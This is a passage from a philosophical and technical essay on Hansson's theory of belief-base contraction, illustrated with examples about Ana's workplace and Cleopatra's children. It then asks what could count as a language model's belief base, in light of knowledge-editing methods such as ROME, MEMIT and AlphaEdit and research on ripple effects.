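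Neither base contains ¬t, but both imply it, through l and the one-workplace rule. The contraction therefore has to remove something. The 1985 AGM paper introduced a way of doing this, called partial meet contraction, and Hansson adapted it to bases. It starts from the remainders, the largest subsets that do not imply the sentence in question. Logicians write A⊥p for the set of all remainders of A with respect to p. For the two bases they are:

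- A⊥¬t contains {l, l→f} and {l→f, ¬(l∧t)}.
- B⊥¬t contains {l, l→f, f} and {l→f, ¬(l∧t), f}.

A selection function γ then picks out the best remainders, in whatever sense of "best" the believer favours. It must pick at least one if there are any. The result of the contraction is what the selected remainders have in common:

A÷p = ⋂γ(A⊥p)

If p is a tautology, every set implies it, so there are no remainders and the contraction leaves A unchanged. A selection function that always picks a single remainder gives maxichoice contraction, and one that always picks all the remainders gives full meet contraction.

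If the believer is more confident that Ana has only one workplace than that it is in Lyon, they select the remainder that contains the rule and then add t. The first row of the table shows the result. The other rows show what happens if they prefer to keep l or have no preference.

| Selected remainders | Base A after learning t | Base B after learning t |
|---|---|---|
| The one with the rule | {l→f, ¬(l∧t), t}: no view on f | {l→f, ¬(l∧t), f, t}: f survives |
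| The one with l | {l, l→f, t}: f still follows | {l, l→f, f, t}: f survives |
| Both (full meet) | {l→f, t}: no view on f | {l→f, f, t}: f survives |

When the believer keeps the rule, f is lost from A because l was its only support, but it remains in B because nothing there counted against it. The believer with base A no longer has a view on whether Ana lives in France.

In Hansson's terms, A and B are statically equivalent, since they have the same consequences, but not dynamically equivalent, since revising them with the same new information can give different results. Two statically equivalent bases can even lead to opposite beliefs. In the standard example, p is the claim that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy, and q is the claim that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe's base is {p, q} and Bob's is {p, p↔q}, so they have the same beliefs. Both then learn that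 the party will not support the subsidy. Abe still believes that Ms Smith will vote for it, while Bob now believes that she won't.

Because of this sensitivity, a base can also respond to differences in wording that the believer never meant to matter. Suppose someone records "Ana works in Lyon and lives in France" as a single sentence, l∧f. If they then learn t and keep the rule, they have to give up the whole sentence, including f. If they had recorded l and f separately, they would have kept f. In *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically*, Falakh, Rudolph and Sauerwald (2021) note that many theorists expect the content of a revised belief state to depend only on the content of what went into it, but describe this expectation as slightly more controversial than the others. AGM meets it, and Hansson's theory deliberately doesn't. Fermé, Herzig and Martinez defend his choice in *On the Logic of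 Theory Base Change* (2025) by arguing that the way a base expresses its content is part of its meaning. This argument is convincing when the sentences record what the believer holds separately, as with Abe and Bob, but much less so when a conjunction is only an accident of style. Anyone who applies the theory therefore has to decide how to divide the believer's opinions into sentences before revising anything.

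### Kernels and incision functions

Hansson's second construction, from 1994, is kernel contraction. A p-kernel is a subset of the base that implies p but would no longer imply it if any member were removed. An incision function chooses at least one sentence from every p-kernel, and kernel contraction removes exactly the chosen sentences. The remaining sentences can't imply p, because they contain no complete p-kernel.

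A and B have the same single ¬t-kernel, {l, ¬(l∧t)}. The believer can cut l, the rule, or both, the same three options the remainders gave. The conditional l→f is in no ¬t-kernel, so the believer never cuts it. More generally, a sentence that belongs to no p-kernel belongs to every remainder. A remainder is as large as it can be without implying p, so adding a missing sentence to it would imply p, and that sentence would then belong to a p-kernel.

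Kernels also show why deleting the sentence that states a belief is often not enough to give up the belief. To stop believing that Ana lives in France, the believer with base B has to remove at least one sentence from each of two f-kernels, {f} and {l, l→f}. If they delete only f, they are left with base A, which still implies f.

The two constructions come apart when kernels overlap. Let n be "Ana is a nurse in Lyon", which implies l, and take the base {l, n, ¬(l∧t)}. It has two ¬t-kernels:

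- {l, ¬(l∧t)}
- {n, ¬(l∧t)}

The base's remainders are {l, n} and {¬(l∧t)}, so partial meet contraction can keep both beliefs about Lyon, only the rule ¬(l∧t), or nothing. An incision function allows more results. It can cut the rule from the first kernel and n from the second, which leaves {l}. Cutting n was unnecessary, because removing the rule already breaks both kernels. It can also cut l from the first kernel and the rule from the second, which leaves {n}. This is even stranger, because n implies l, so the believer still believes l after removing it from the base.

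*Kernel Contraction and Base Dependence* (Oveisi, Delgrande and colleagues, 2017) describes a condition called relative closure, under which a contraction must not remove a base sentence that the remaining sentences still imply. This condition excludes the second result but allows the first, since l does not imply n. Kernel contractions that meet it are called saturated. Every partial meet contraction on a base is a kernel contraction, but some kernel contractions, including some saturated ones, are not partial meet contractions.

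### What a base contraction must satisfy

The constructions say how to contract a base. Hansson also showed which general conditions they amount to. According to his representation theorem, an operation ÷ on a base A is a partial meet contraction if and only if it satisfies four postulates:

| Postulate | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Success | If p ∉ Cn(∅), then p ∉ Cn(A÷p). |
| Inclusion | A÷p ⊆ A |
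| Relevance | If q ∈ A and q ∉ A÷p, then there is a set A′ with A÷p ⊆ A′ ⊆ A such that p ∉ Cn(A′) but p ∈ Cn(A′ ∪ {q}). |
| Uniformity | If exactly the same subsets of A imply p as imply q, then A÷p = A÷q. |

Success for contraction requires that the believer stop believing p, unless p is a tautology. The base must therefore no longer imply p, so deleting p from it may not be enough.

Inclusion is more restrictive for a base than for a closed set. A believer who gives up "Ana works in Lyon" might sensibly fall back on "Ana works in Lyon or in Turin". A closed set already contains that weaker sentence and can keep it, but base A lacks it, so Inclusion rules it out. Fermé and colleagues mention pseudo-contraction, an alternative that only requires the result's consequences to follow from the original base. It allows such weakening, but it is computationally much more complex. It can also give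 the same result for two bases with the same closure, which removes the contrast that bases were meant to capture.

Relevance prevents unnecessary losses. Suppose someone contracts A by ¬t and keeps only the rule, dropping both l and l→f. Relevance permits dropping l→f only if some set between what they kept and the original base does not imply ¬t but would if l→f were added. No such set exists, because the rule alone doesn't imply ¬t even with l→f, and the rule together with l already implies it. Dropping l→f therefore violates relevance. Relevance also rules out responding to the news about Turin by discarding the entire base, although the six basic postulates for revising a belief set permit the equivalent.

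Uniformity extends the idea that equivalent inputs should have the same effect. It requires contraction by two sentences to have the same result whenever exactly the same subsets of the base imply them, even if the sentences are not logically equivalent. In base A, the subsets that contain both l and the rule are the only ones that imply "Ana does not work in Turin", and the only ones that imply "Ana works in Lyon and not in Turin". Contracting A by either sentence must therefore have the same result.

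Kernel contraction satisfies the same postulates, except that the weaker Core-retainment replaces Relevance. Core-retainment does not require A′ to include everything the believer kept, so A′ can be any subset of A that does not imply p but does once q is added. In the nurse example, if the contraction leaves only {l}, the loss of n satisfies Core-retainment because n and the rule together imply ¬t. It violates Relevance because A′ would have to contain l as well as the rule, and those two already imply ¬t without n.

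### The same news on the closed set

Applied to the belief set K = Cn(A), partial meet contraction gives very different results. In a language with only these three atomic sentences there are eight possible worlds, and K is true in just one of them, where Ana works in Lyon, doesn't work in Turin and lives in France. The worlds in which t is true number four:

| World | Works in Lyon | Works in Turin | Lives in France |
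|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | yes | no |

Contracting K by ¬t means treating at least one of these four worlds as possible again. Each remainder of K contains the sentences that are true in both the original world and one of the four, so K has four remainders, while base A has two. Counting logically equivalent sentences as one, K has 128 members. Each remainder keeps 64 of them, and only eight are in all four remainders.

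Full meet contraction keeps only those eight. It makes all four worlds possible again, and adding t then removes the original world. This leaves exactly the worlds where t is true, so the revised belief set is Cn({t}). The believer has learned where Ana works but forgotten everything else. Full meet revision of the base A gave {l→f, t}, which is cautious but reasonable for someone who could not choose between l and the rule.

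The closed set does so badly because it treats derived beliefs the same as the others. K contains ¬t, so it also contains ¬t∨¬f, which follows from it. Nobody would think of holding this disjunction as a separate belief, but together with f, "Ana lives in France", it implies ¬t. Removing ¬t therefore means giving up either the disjunction or f, and full meet contraction, which favours neither, drops both. It also drops every other belief that t doesn't imply, so a believer who knows that water boils at 100 °C at sea level loses that belief too.

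Keeping as many beliefs as possible does not help. Suppose the believer has no view on whether it rained in Lima yesterday. Their belief set contains ¬t, so it also contains both "If Ana works in Turin, it rained in Lima" and "If Ana works in Turin, it did not rain in Lima". A single remainder must contain exactly one of these conditionals. If the believer selects one remainder and adds t, they acquire a belief about the weather in Lima from learning where Ana works. A base avoids this as long as neither conditional is in it. For a closed set, the selection function has to be chosen so that the believer neither forgets everything nor acquires an opinion on everything.

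### Recovery

The theorem for contracting belief sets has a postulate that the theorem for bases lacks. It is called Recovery:

K ⊆ (K÷p)+p

Under the Recovery postulate, someone who gives up p and then accepts it again regains everything they believed before. The postulate is meant to limit what a contraction discards, because if it discarded too much, accepting p again would not restore the earlier beliefs. Recovery seems right in some cases. For example, someone who thinks they have lost the dollar in their pocket, and then finds it there, seems to return to their original beliefs.

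Partial meet contraction of a closed set K by p always satisfies Recovery, whichever remainders the believer selects. If q is in K, then so is p→q, because q implies it and K is closed. Adding p→q to a set X that does not imply p cannot make it imply p. If X and p→q together implied p, then X alone would imply (p→q)→p, which is logically equivalent to p. Every remainder contains as much of K as it can without implying p, so it contains p→q. The contracted set is the intersection of the selected remainders, so it contains p→q too, and adding p back restores q.

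These leftover conditionals also make Recovery implausible. In the best-known counterexample, due to Hansson, someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son (p) and a daughter (q). A knowledgeable friend tells them that the book is a historical novel, so they give up the belief that she had any children, p∨q. Under Recovery, their belief set still contains "If Cleopatra had a child, she had a son" and "If Cleopatra had a child, she had a daughter". When they later learn from a reliable source that she did have a child, they must therefore again believe that she had both a son and a daughter, although their only source for either was the novel.

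Each member of the base {p, q} implies p∨q, so giving up p∨q means removing both, which leaves the base empty. When the believer accepts p∨q again, the base becomes {p∨q}. They now believe that Cleopatra had a child but don't know whether it was a boy or a girl.

In another counterexample to Recovery, someone believes that George is a mass murderer, and hence a criminal. They receive information that makes them give up the belief that he is a criminal, so they also give up the belief that he is a mass murderer. Then they learn that he is a shoplifter. Since shoplifters are criminals, Recovery implies that they also regain the belief that he is a mass murderer.

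A defender of Recovery can reply that the Cleopatra story relies on information that the belief set leaves out. The friend's remark undermines p and q by discrediting their source, whereas the contraction only specifies that p∨q has to go. Without the novel, it is less clear that the believer should drop conditionals such as "If Cleopatra had a child, she had a son". But a defender who replies this way accepts that what someone should believe after a contraction can depend on what their beliefs rested on, which a closed set doesn't record. The base {p, q} leaves out the novel too, but it does record that the believer never held those conditionals as beliefs of their own.

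For closed sets, Core-retainment implies Recovery, although it may look milder because it only forbids removing sentences that do not help to imply p. A closed set that contains q also contains the conditional p→q. This conditional does not help to imply p, so Core-retainment requires the set to keep it when p is removed, and adding p back then restores q. Most bases contain few such conditionals, so Core-retainment usually does not have this effect on them.

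Ana's case works in the same way. Suppose the believer with base A hears that Ana may not live in France and contracts by f. The only f-kernel is {l, l→f}. They trust the conditional more than the report about her job, so they give up l:

A÷f = {l→f, ¬(l∧t)}

Then they hear that she does live in France after all, and add f:

(A÷f) ∪ {f} = {l→f, ¬(l∧t), f}

The resulting base implies that Ana lives in France (f) but no longer implies that she works in Lyon (l), and it leaves open where she works. This is sensible, because millions of people live in France without working in Lyon. With the closed set K, however, l must return. Because K contains l, it also contains "If Ana lives in France, she works in Lyon", and every way of contracting by f leaves that conditional in place, so adding f back restores l.

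Fermé and colleagues show that any base contraction that satisfies Success and Inclusion can be turned into one that satisfies Recovery. Whenever the believer removes a sentence q to give up p, they replace it with p→q, unless p and q are logically equivalent. Ana would therefore replace l with f→l.

Fermé and colleagues use this to define a new operation, reformulation, which makes a derived belief explicit without changing what the base implies. They suggest applying it, for example, to a contract that implies an important term without stating it. Reformulating A to make f explicit, while giving up l in the contraction step, produces {l→f, ¬(l∧t), f→l, f}. This base has the same closure as A and B, but l is now derived from f. If the believer then learns t and keeps the rule, they must give up f or f→l. If they give up f, the remaining beliefs imply that Ana does not live in France. Three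 bases with the same closure can therefore leave the believer with no view on f, with f, or with ¬f after learning t.

### Can a belief set imitate a base?

Someone who prefers belief sets can accept all these examples and still deny that they require bases. On this view Abe and Bob have the same beliefs but different dispositions to revise them. Abe's selection function favours q over p↔q, and Bob's does the reverse. AGM already includes selection functions, so the belief set can stay closed.

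The same applies to A and B. Each entry in the earlier table of revised bases corresponds to a choice among the four worlds in which Ana works in Turin:

| Preference | Worlds chosen to imitate A | Worlds chosen to imitate B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the rule | 3, 4 | 3 |
| Keep l | 1 | 1 |
| No preference (full meet on the base) | 1, 3, 4 | 1, 3 |

For every base and every way of revising it, some selection function on the belief set K gives exactly the same beliefs after any single revision. This is because the closure of the revised base satisfies all six basic AGM postulates for revision, and by AGM's representation theorem, every operation that satisfies those postulates is a partial meet revision of the belief set.

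Contraction is harder to imitate because of Recovery, but Hansson, in *Theory contraction and base contraction unified*, a paper from 1993, dealt with it as well. A base-generated contraction of K contracts a base for K and closes the result, so that K÷p = Cn(A−p), where − is the contraction on the base. Hansson gave conditions that characterize such operations without mentioning the base. For a consistent K and partial meet contraction on some finite base, there are eight. Closure, Success, Inclusion, Vacuity and Extensionality are familiar from AGM, and the other three replace Recovery:

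- Finitude: there is a finite set X such that every contraction K÷p equals Cn(X′) for some X′ ⊆ X.
- Symmetry: if exactly the same contractions of K imply p as imply q, then K÷p = K÷q.
- Conservativity: if K÷q is not a subset of K÷p, then for some r, K÷r includes K÷p and does not imply p, but K÷r and K÷q together do imply p.

Symmetry resembles Uniformity, and Conservativity serves much of the same purpose as Relevance, since it allows a loss only when what the believer lost could have helped bring p back. Given this characterization, someone who saw only the closed sets before and after a single change could not tell whether the believer was revising a base or using a belief set with the right mechanism. A base would therefore be dispensable if its only value were that it produced different beliefs after a single change.

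The need for finite storage doesn't decide the question in Hansson's favour either. Any program has to represent a belief set by finitely many sentences, but as Falakh and colleagues explain, those sentences can be just a compact description of the closed set. A program can store them and still revise in a way that doesn't depend on how they divide up the content. Revising a finite base can also take a lot of computation, because finding kernels or remainders requires testing what sets of sentences imply. Almeida and Casals argue that the theory of belief bases is now mature enough to implement in working agents, even though they describe AGM revision as intractable in the worst case.

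Despite this objection, the base view can still explain where the selection mechanism comes from. Even in the tiny language of l, t and f, K conflicts with 127 consistent inputs that differ in content, and a selection function has to choose among worlds for each of them. The three sentences of base A supply much of the structure needed for these choices. Full meet revision of A makes no selection and still gives a reasonable answer, whereas full meet revision of K leaves only the input and its consequences. Finitude also requires the imitation to draw all its results from the subsets of one finite set X, so X functions as a base.

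Attempts to encode this structure on the closed set also tend to start from a base. In *Just Because*, Rott (1998) used entrenchment, a ranking of beliefs by how reluctant someone should be to give them up. He derived a positive and a negative version from the structure of a base, and only the negative one, which is more fine-grained, succeeded in approximating base changes on the closed set. He wanted to respect the intuition that people who give up a belief should also withdraw all and only the beliefs they held "just because" they held it. In base A, f is held just because l is, but the closed set doesn't show this unless someone adds a ranking that does.

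Theorists have also tried to contract belief sets without satisfying Recovery and without using a base. The most plausible attempt, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, is severe withdrawal, which Rott and Maurice Pagnucco studied in 2000. When p is given up, it keeps a belief q only if q is more entrenched than p. But this makes unrelated beliefs depend on each other. If a scholar believes that her car is parked outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, then for at least one of these beliefs, giving it up forces her to give up the other. How to construct a plausible contraction for belief sets that doesn't satisfy Recovery is still an open problem, according to the Encyclopedia.

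The imitation also becomes harder when beliefs change more than once. A selection function for K determines only how to revise K, and after the first revision the believer has a different belief set. The believer with base A who learned t and kept the rule now has the base {l→f, ¬(l∧t), t}, which implies ¬l. If the news about Turin was a mistake and Ana works in Lyon after all, they must break the only ¬l-kernel, {¬(l∧t), t}, to accept l. If they still trust the rule, they drop t, which takes them back to base A, and they again conclude that Ana lives in France.

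A closed set that contains ¬l also contains both "If Ana works in Lyon, she lives in France" and "If Ana works in Lyon, she does not live in France". The believer held the first all along and acquired the second only as a by-product of ¬l, but the set does not distinguish them. When l returns, a selection function has to favour the first, and the function for K does not determine the choice for this new set. A defender of belief sets can specify how the selection function changes along with the beliefs, and much of the work on repeated revision looks for ways to do this. With a base, the believer still has to choose between the rule and t, but needs no extra record of which conditional was held independently of ¬l, because only that one is in the base.

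## What could count as a language model's belief base

Ana's example stipulates the three members of base A. Nobody has such a list for a language model, so applying Hansson's theory to one requires finding its base first.

A candidate for the base has to meet three conditions:

- Its members are sentence-like. Each can be true or false and can imply or contradict others, since otherwise there would be no kernels or remainders.
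- The model holds each member in its own right, and would not lose it just because it lost some other belief.
- Someone can remove one member and leave the rest in place.

### The training data

A training corpus resembles a belief base in that it consists largely of sentences, any of which someone with access can delete, but the model does not believe every one of them. The corpus includes novels, jokes, old news and people contradicting each other, and because of the contradictions its logical closure is the entire language. In the Cleopatra example, the believer's two beliefs came from a novel, but the novel was not in their base. Training data is likewise the source of what a model affirms, but only a loose record of it.

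Deleting a sentence from the corpus also doesn't change a model that is already trained. Even a model retrained without that sentence would usually learn the same fact from other texts. Slocum and colleagues used tens of thousands of synthetic documents when they implanted false facts through further training, so any one document probably contributed very little.

### Immediate answers

B_0(M) is the set of sentences a model affirms without written reasoning. One could treat B_0(M) as the base and whatever written reasoning adds as the derived beliefs, which would fit Harman's advice about clutter.

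However, many immediate answers are derived. If a model immediately says yes to "Shakespeare wrote Hamlet or Dickens wrote Hamlet", that disjunction is in B_0(M), although it is the standard example of a belief held only because it follows from another. Models can also combine facts within their layers before they write anything, as Llama 3 8B did on about half of the multi-hop questions in Liu and colleagues' tests. So an immediate answer may come from a stored fact or a quick inference, and B_0(M) doesn't show which.

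No one can remove a sentence from B_0(M) directly. The set describes a model's behaviour, so changing it requires changing something else, such as the weights or the prompt. It is therefore natural to look for the base in the weights.

### The key-value picture of stored facts

Each layer of a transformer has an attention module, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward module, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward module contains two matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the token's current state into a vector k, called the key. The second, W, turns the key into a value v = Wk, which the module adds to the token's state.

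ROME edits this lookup table, where k stands for the subject and v for what the model recalls about it. Meng and colleagues hypothesized that several middle layers add such values at the end of the subject's name, and that attention in higher layers then copies the accumulated information to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

One matrix can hold many pairs. Suppose the keys k₁, …, kₙ have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Then the matrix

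W = v₁k₁ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ

returns exactly vᵢ when it multiplies kᵢ, because all the other terms give zero. Even in this ideal case, the pairs share the same entries of W, so nobody can delete a pair by finding its cell and clearing it. Real keys overlap, so W can usually only approximate the pairs. The best approximation minimizes the sum of the squared errors ‖Wkᵢ − vᵢ‖².

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit write new pairs into such a matrix. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), ROME and MEMIT share the goal of memorizing new pairs while preserving old ones, but ROME requires the new pair to fit exactly, whereas MEMIT only minimizes the error.

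MEMIT, the method introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, works in these steps:

1. For each new fact, search for a hidden state at the subject's last token that makes the model output the new object.
2. Divide the gap between this state and the current one roughly equally among several layers, which are layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights.
3. In each of these layers, from the lowest up, collect the keys of the new facts in a matrix K₁ and the changes wanted in their values in a matrix R. Then add Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹ to W.

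Here C₀ stands for the old keys. It is the average of kkᵀ over a sample of inputs, multiplied by a number that sets how much weight the old pairs get relative to the new ones.

AlphaEdit protects old pairs more strictly. It restricts Δ to the null space of keys from a sample of knowledge unrelated to the edit, as Park, Kim and Jo (2025) explain in *SUIT*. For such a key k₀, Δk₀ = 0, so (W + Δ)k₀ = Wk₀ and the layer's output stays the same.

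These methods are good at writing new facts into a model. After MEMIT put 10,000 facts into GPT-J, the model gave the new answer for 96.7% of them, compared with 21.0% when ROME made the same edits one after another. *AlphaEdit* (2024) reports a 99.75% success rate for GPT-J on CounterFact, a set of false facts written for testing edits.

If each key-value pair corresponded to one belief, the pairs would make a good belief base. But according to "Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer", MEMIT's designers have no access to the old keys and values, because pretraining is opaque, and C₀ is only an aggregate statistic of the old keys. An editor can therefore add a pair but can't list the existing ones, and base contraction starts from such a list.

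### Why a stored pair is not a separate belief

ROME and MEMIT compute a key from the subject's name and some random text before it, so the key does not specify a relation. In "Ana works in", the model processes "Ana" before "works in", so the key at "Ana" cannot encode the relation, although *EvoEdit* (2025) describes it as encoding both subject and relation. The same key has to serve for where Ana works, where she lives and what she is allergic to, so its value is more like a collection of facts about her than a single sentence.

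This causes trouble when someone makes two edits about the same subject. If both use the key k but need different values v₁ and v₂, the squared error on these two pairs alone is smallest when Wk = (v₁ + v₂)/2, which may not produce either answer. Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *ChainEdit* when they used MEMIT to edit facts together with their consequences. In Llama 3 8B, the success rate for the original edits fell from 99.8% to 90.0%, which they attribute to MEMIT's handling of several facts with the same subject. A variant of MEMIT designed to fix this kept the rate at 98.2%.

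Facts about different subjects also interfere. The formula for ROME implies that an edit with key k shifts the output for another key k′ by

(v − Wk) · (kᵀC⁻¹k′)/(kᵀC⁻¹k)

The fraction on the right measures how much the two keys overlap. It equals 1 when k′ = k, and the edit leaves the second subject unaffected only if the fraction is 0. Park and colleagues argue that keys contain components that many subjects share, such as those for being a proper noun, and that these components cause an edit to affect unrelated subjects. They estimated the shared components from 10,000 entities and removed them from the key before editing. They also restricted the value in a similar way. The combined method preserved unrelated facts much better than AlphaEdit did.

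It is also not clear that these associations distinguish a sentence from its negation. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, edited models to give Syria as Leonardo DiCaprio's country of citizenship. When given the prompt "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of", the edited models still answered "Syria". Across many edits, the probability of the new answer rose almost in step in the original and negated sentences. The edits seem to have strengthened a link between two names without specifying how they are related. But the models were GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, and models of that generation may have handled negation badly in general.

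The feed-forward layers are only part of what produces an edited answer. In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) compared each component's contribution to the new and old answers before and after successful edits. Attention in the middle and later layers contributed most to the new answer, while the feed-forward modules contributed very little in GPT-2 XL and a modest amount in Llama 2 7B. Both kinds of module helped suppress the old answer. These results are compatible with Meng and colleagues' account, in which attention reads out what the feed-forward layers have stored, but they mean that a stored pair amounts to a belief only together with the attention modules that read it. Cao and colleagues also cite Hase and others (2023), who found that tracing where a model recalls a fact is a poor guide to where an edit will work.

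Finally, an edit may leave the old association in place. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) describes a sparse mask that undoes edits by removing the excess attention that sustains them. A single mask recovered the original facts for over 80% of the edits used to train it and 70% of held-out edits. If each edit had replaced its own record, a mask trained on some edits would be unlikely to undo others. The finding concerns facts that people inserted, so it doesn't show that facts from ordinary training also depend on a shared mechanism. But it does suggest that these edits only hide the old belief, whereas contraction requires removing it.

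No published work seems to treat a model's edited weights as a belief base in Hansson's sense. Hase and colleagues discuss AGM but judge edits against a Bayesian standard, which concerns degrees of belief. I think the key-value account is best read as describing how a model recalls properties of a subject. It explains how an editor can change an answer, but it doesn't divide what the model knows into separate beliefs.

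### Double storage

A language model may store a fact in its weights even if it could derive that fact from others stored there. For example, an encyclopaedia that says a museum is in Lyon will often also say that it is in France, and a model trained on the text is trained to predict both statements.

Asking a model questions cannot reveal whether it memorized a belief or derived it from others. Suppose one model derives the museum's country from its city and another has memorized both. The two models give the same answers, like Ana's bases A and B, and would differ only in how they respond to a change in what they believe.

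Dong and colleagues give an example of such a change, in which a model edited to name a new president of the United States may still name the previous president's wife as first lady. If the model had derived its answer from the president's name, the answer should have changed too, so the old answer probably has independent support. To handle such cases, they extracted rules from Wikidata, a large public database of facts, including the rule that the first lady is the president's spouse. They kept the rules that the model rated as generally true, used them to find the facts an edit should affect, and edited those facts too. On questions about logical consequences, Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 18.6% to 58.7%.

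This fits double storage but does not prove it. An edit can also replace an answer that the model previously derived, so an editor's ability to change a consequence separately doesn't show that the model stored it separately before the edit.

### Removing the support

Since a derived belief falls with its support, removing the support can serve as a test. Let p be a belief that may support q:

1. Check that the model affirms p, q and the link between them, p → q, in several wordings and with the same allowance n for written reasoning.
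2. Remove p without adding anything that implies q or ¬q, and check that the model no longer affirms p.
3. Ask about q again, with the same n.
4. Ask about facts that don't depend on p, including other facts about the same subject, to see whether the removal caused general damage.
5. Restore p and see whether q returns.

If an edit that removes p also removes q but leaves unrelated facts intact, and restoring p brings q back, the model was probably deriving q from p. Restoring p helps rule out accidental damage to a separate record of q.

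The result is harder to interpret if q survives. The model may hold q independently, or another kernel may imply it. Someone testing whether the model's belief about a museum's country depends on its belief about the city must also consider whether the model can infer the country from the museum's name or founder. The removal may also have failed. Hidden facts have been recovered with a mask, which suggests that removals often fail.

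The link in the first step needs to be one the model accepts, but Dong and colleagues point out that benchmark questions take their intermediate facts from an outside database. If the expected answer on a test is that someone who studied at a certain university lives in the city where the university is, a model that places the university in a different city can reason correctly from the edit and still be marked wrong.

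The main practical obstacle is the second step, because editing methods replace one object with another rather than simply removing a fact. Suppose an edit changes the museum's location in the model from Lyon to Turin, and the model stops saying that the museum is in France. The model may have derived "The museum is in France" from its being in Lyon. But it may also have held that belief independently and given it up because it conflicts with the new location, as a good reasoner should. A replacement that is compatible with the old consequence is more informative. For example, if the edit moves Ana's job to Turin, she could still live in France.

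Training a model from scratch on an artificial corpus makes it easier to know which facts support which. Hase and colleagues wrote such a corpus using names from Wikidata, and made some properties depend on others, so that someone who had studied at a particular school of architecture was more likely to be an architect. They trained a model on the corpus, edited its facts and compared its probabilities with those of a Bayesian model fitted to the same data. The edits generalized poorly to the facts that depended on them. Because these dependencies are probabilistic, though, a model that loses its support for a fact should usually become less confident in it rather than abandon it.

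*Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) describes a design in which changes spread much better. The model has an addressable memory, and changing the single most active row for a fact always changed the model's answer about that fact. The change also carried over to two-hop questions that depended on the fact, with an average success rate of 0.989. Changing all 320 rows worked no better on either kind of question and affected far more of the other facts handled by the same part of the memory. Even changing one row affected some of these other facts, from about 5% of those with very different internal states to 50% of those with more similar ones. So the rows come closer than ordinary feed-forward weights to being members of a belief base that can be changed one by one, and the model seems to derive its two-hop answers from them.

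### What predicts whether a change spreads

For ordinary models, researchers have looked for a measure that predicts which facts will change with an edit. Qin and colleagues proposed the similarity of gradients. The gradient of a fact is the direction in which to shift the weights to make the model's answer more probable. For two facts x and y, with questions q and answers a, they define:

GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(aᵧ | qᵧ))

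The gradients come from the model before the edit. Their cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

If someone moves the weights a small step η along the gradient of P(x), the probability of x, then the probability of y changes by approximately η∇P(x)·∇P(y). Changing one fact therefore affects another to the extent that their gradients align, whether or not either implies the other.

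Qin and colleagues applied ROME and MEMIT to GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B. They measured how much the correct new answers gained in probability on RippleEdits, a benchmark of facts that should change after an edit. This gain correlated with GradSim, with a correlation that reached 0.85. The data formed two clusters, which Qin and colleagues think correspond to successful and failed edits. Such a split can make a correlation look stronger than it is within either group. Qin and colleagues say they have shown a correlation, not a cause.

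We can learn more about belief bases from the cases where propagation goes wrong. After the edit to DiCaprio's citizenship, the models often answered "Syria" when asked what language he speaks. For that question, the gradient similarity was much higher for "Syria" than for the right answer, "Arabic". In Baichuan, a bilingual model, an edit made in English or Chinese often failed to carry over to the other language, and the similarity was near zero. Qin and colleagues conclude that low similarity explains all of their failure cases, but for negation they found very high similarity between the original and negated sentences, and the change spread easily to the negated sentence when it should not have.

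High propagation scores can be misleading. *PropMEND* (2025) notes that the answers to 31.9% of the propagation questions in its RippleEdits test set appear word for word in the edit. A model that just repeats the new object would get many of those right.

In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026), Baser, Yildiz and colleagues found a predictor of side effects that is stronger than GradSim and takes less compute. They take the model's hidden state at the last token of each subject's name, in one middle layer, and compute the cosine between the states for two facts. They tested this with five editing methods on three models of up to 8 billion weights, using 1,000 pairs of facts for each model. The cosine's rank correlation with how much an unedited fact shifted was between 0.70 and 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for GradSim. They chose pairs that covered a wide range of shifts, which probably raised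 the correlations for both methods.

These correlations use the size of a change regardless of its direction, so a harmful side effect counts as much as a correct inference. The measure also can't identify derived beliefs about a single subject. A model that reads from left to right has the same state at "Ana" in "Ana works in" and "Ana is allergic to", so the cosine for these two facts is 1, even though Ana's allergies don't depend on her job.

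*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) suggests that a change to one fact tends to carry over to another with a similar key, which helps if the second fact needs a compatible change and causes conflict if it needs a different one. Similarity thus predicts how far a change will spread, but how far it should spread depends on the support relations in the base. Similar facts often do support one another, presumably because related facts tend to appear in similar texts, but there is no logical connection between similarity and support. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) measures side effects on the facts whose embeddings are most similar to the edited one, so its test could miss a consequence that the model represents very differently.

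### Agents, simulators and databases

All of this assumes that a model has one set of beliefs. Hase and colleagues discuss the objection that a language model is better understood as a simulator of many agents. It learned from texts by many authors, and representing what an author believes helps it predict that author's text. Jacob Andreas defended this view in 2022, arguing that only the individual agents a model represents in a given context have beliefs. An edit doesn't specify a context, so it is unclear whose beliefs it changes. This could explain why an edit works with some prompts and fails with others that evoke a different author.

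Hase and colleagues reply that developers also train models on human ratings of their answers, which encourages the models to make true and consistent claims in their own name. Hofweber and colleagues argue that this is enough for a model to have its own beliefs. But nobody knows how far this training has changed what models do, and their answers are still much less coherent than people's. So when an edit fails to spread, the cause may be the editing method, the model's limited ability to stay consistent, or a mistaken assumption that it was trying to be consistent.

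On the simulator view, a model could have a separate base for each author it can imitate. The test of removing the support would still make sense if all the prompts evoke the same author. A result for the model's usual assistant persona would then be little evidence of how the model continues a novel.

Another objection is that a model is a database that people fill and consult, with no aim of being consistent. On this view, the people who built the model are responsible if it gives contradictory answers. Hase and colleagues again reply that training on human ratings gives a model a goal beyond storing its training data, but they admit that they don't know how strong this effect is.

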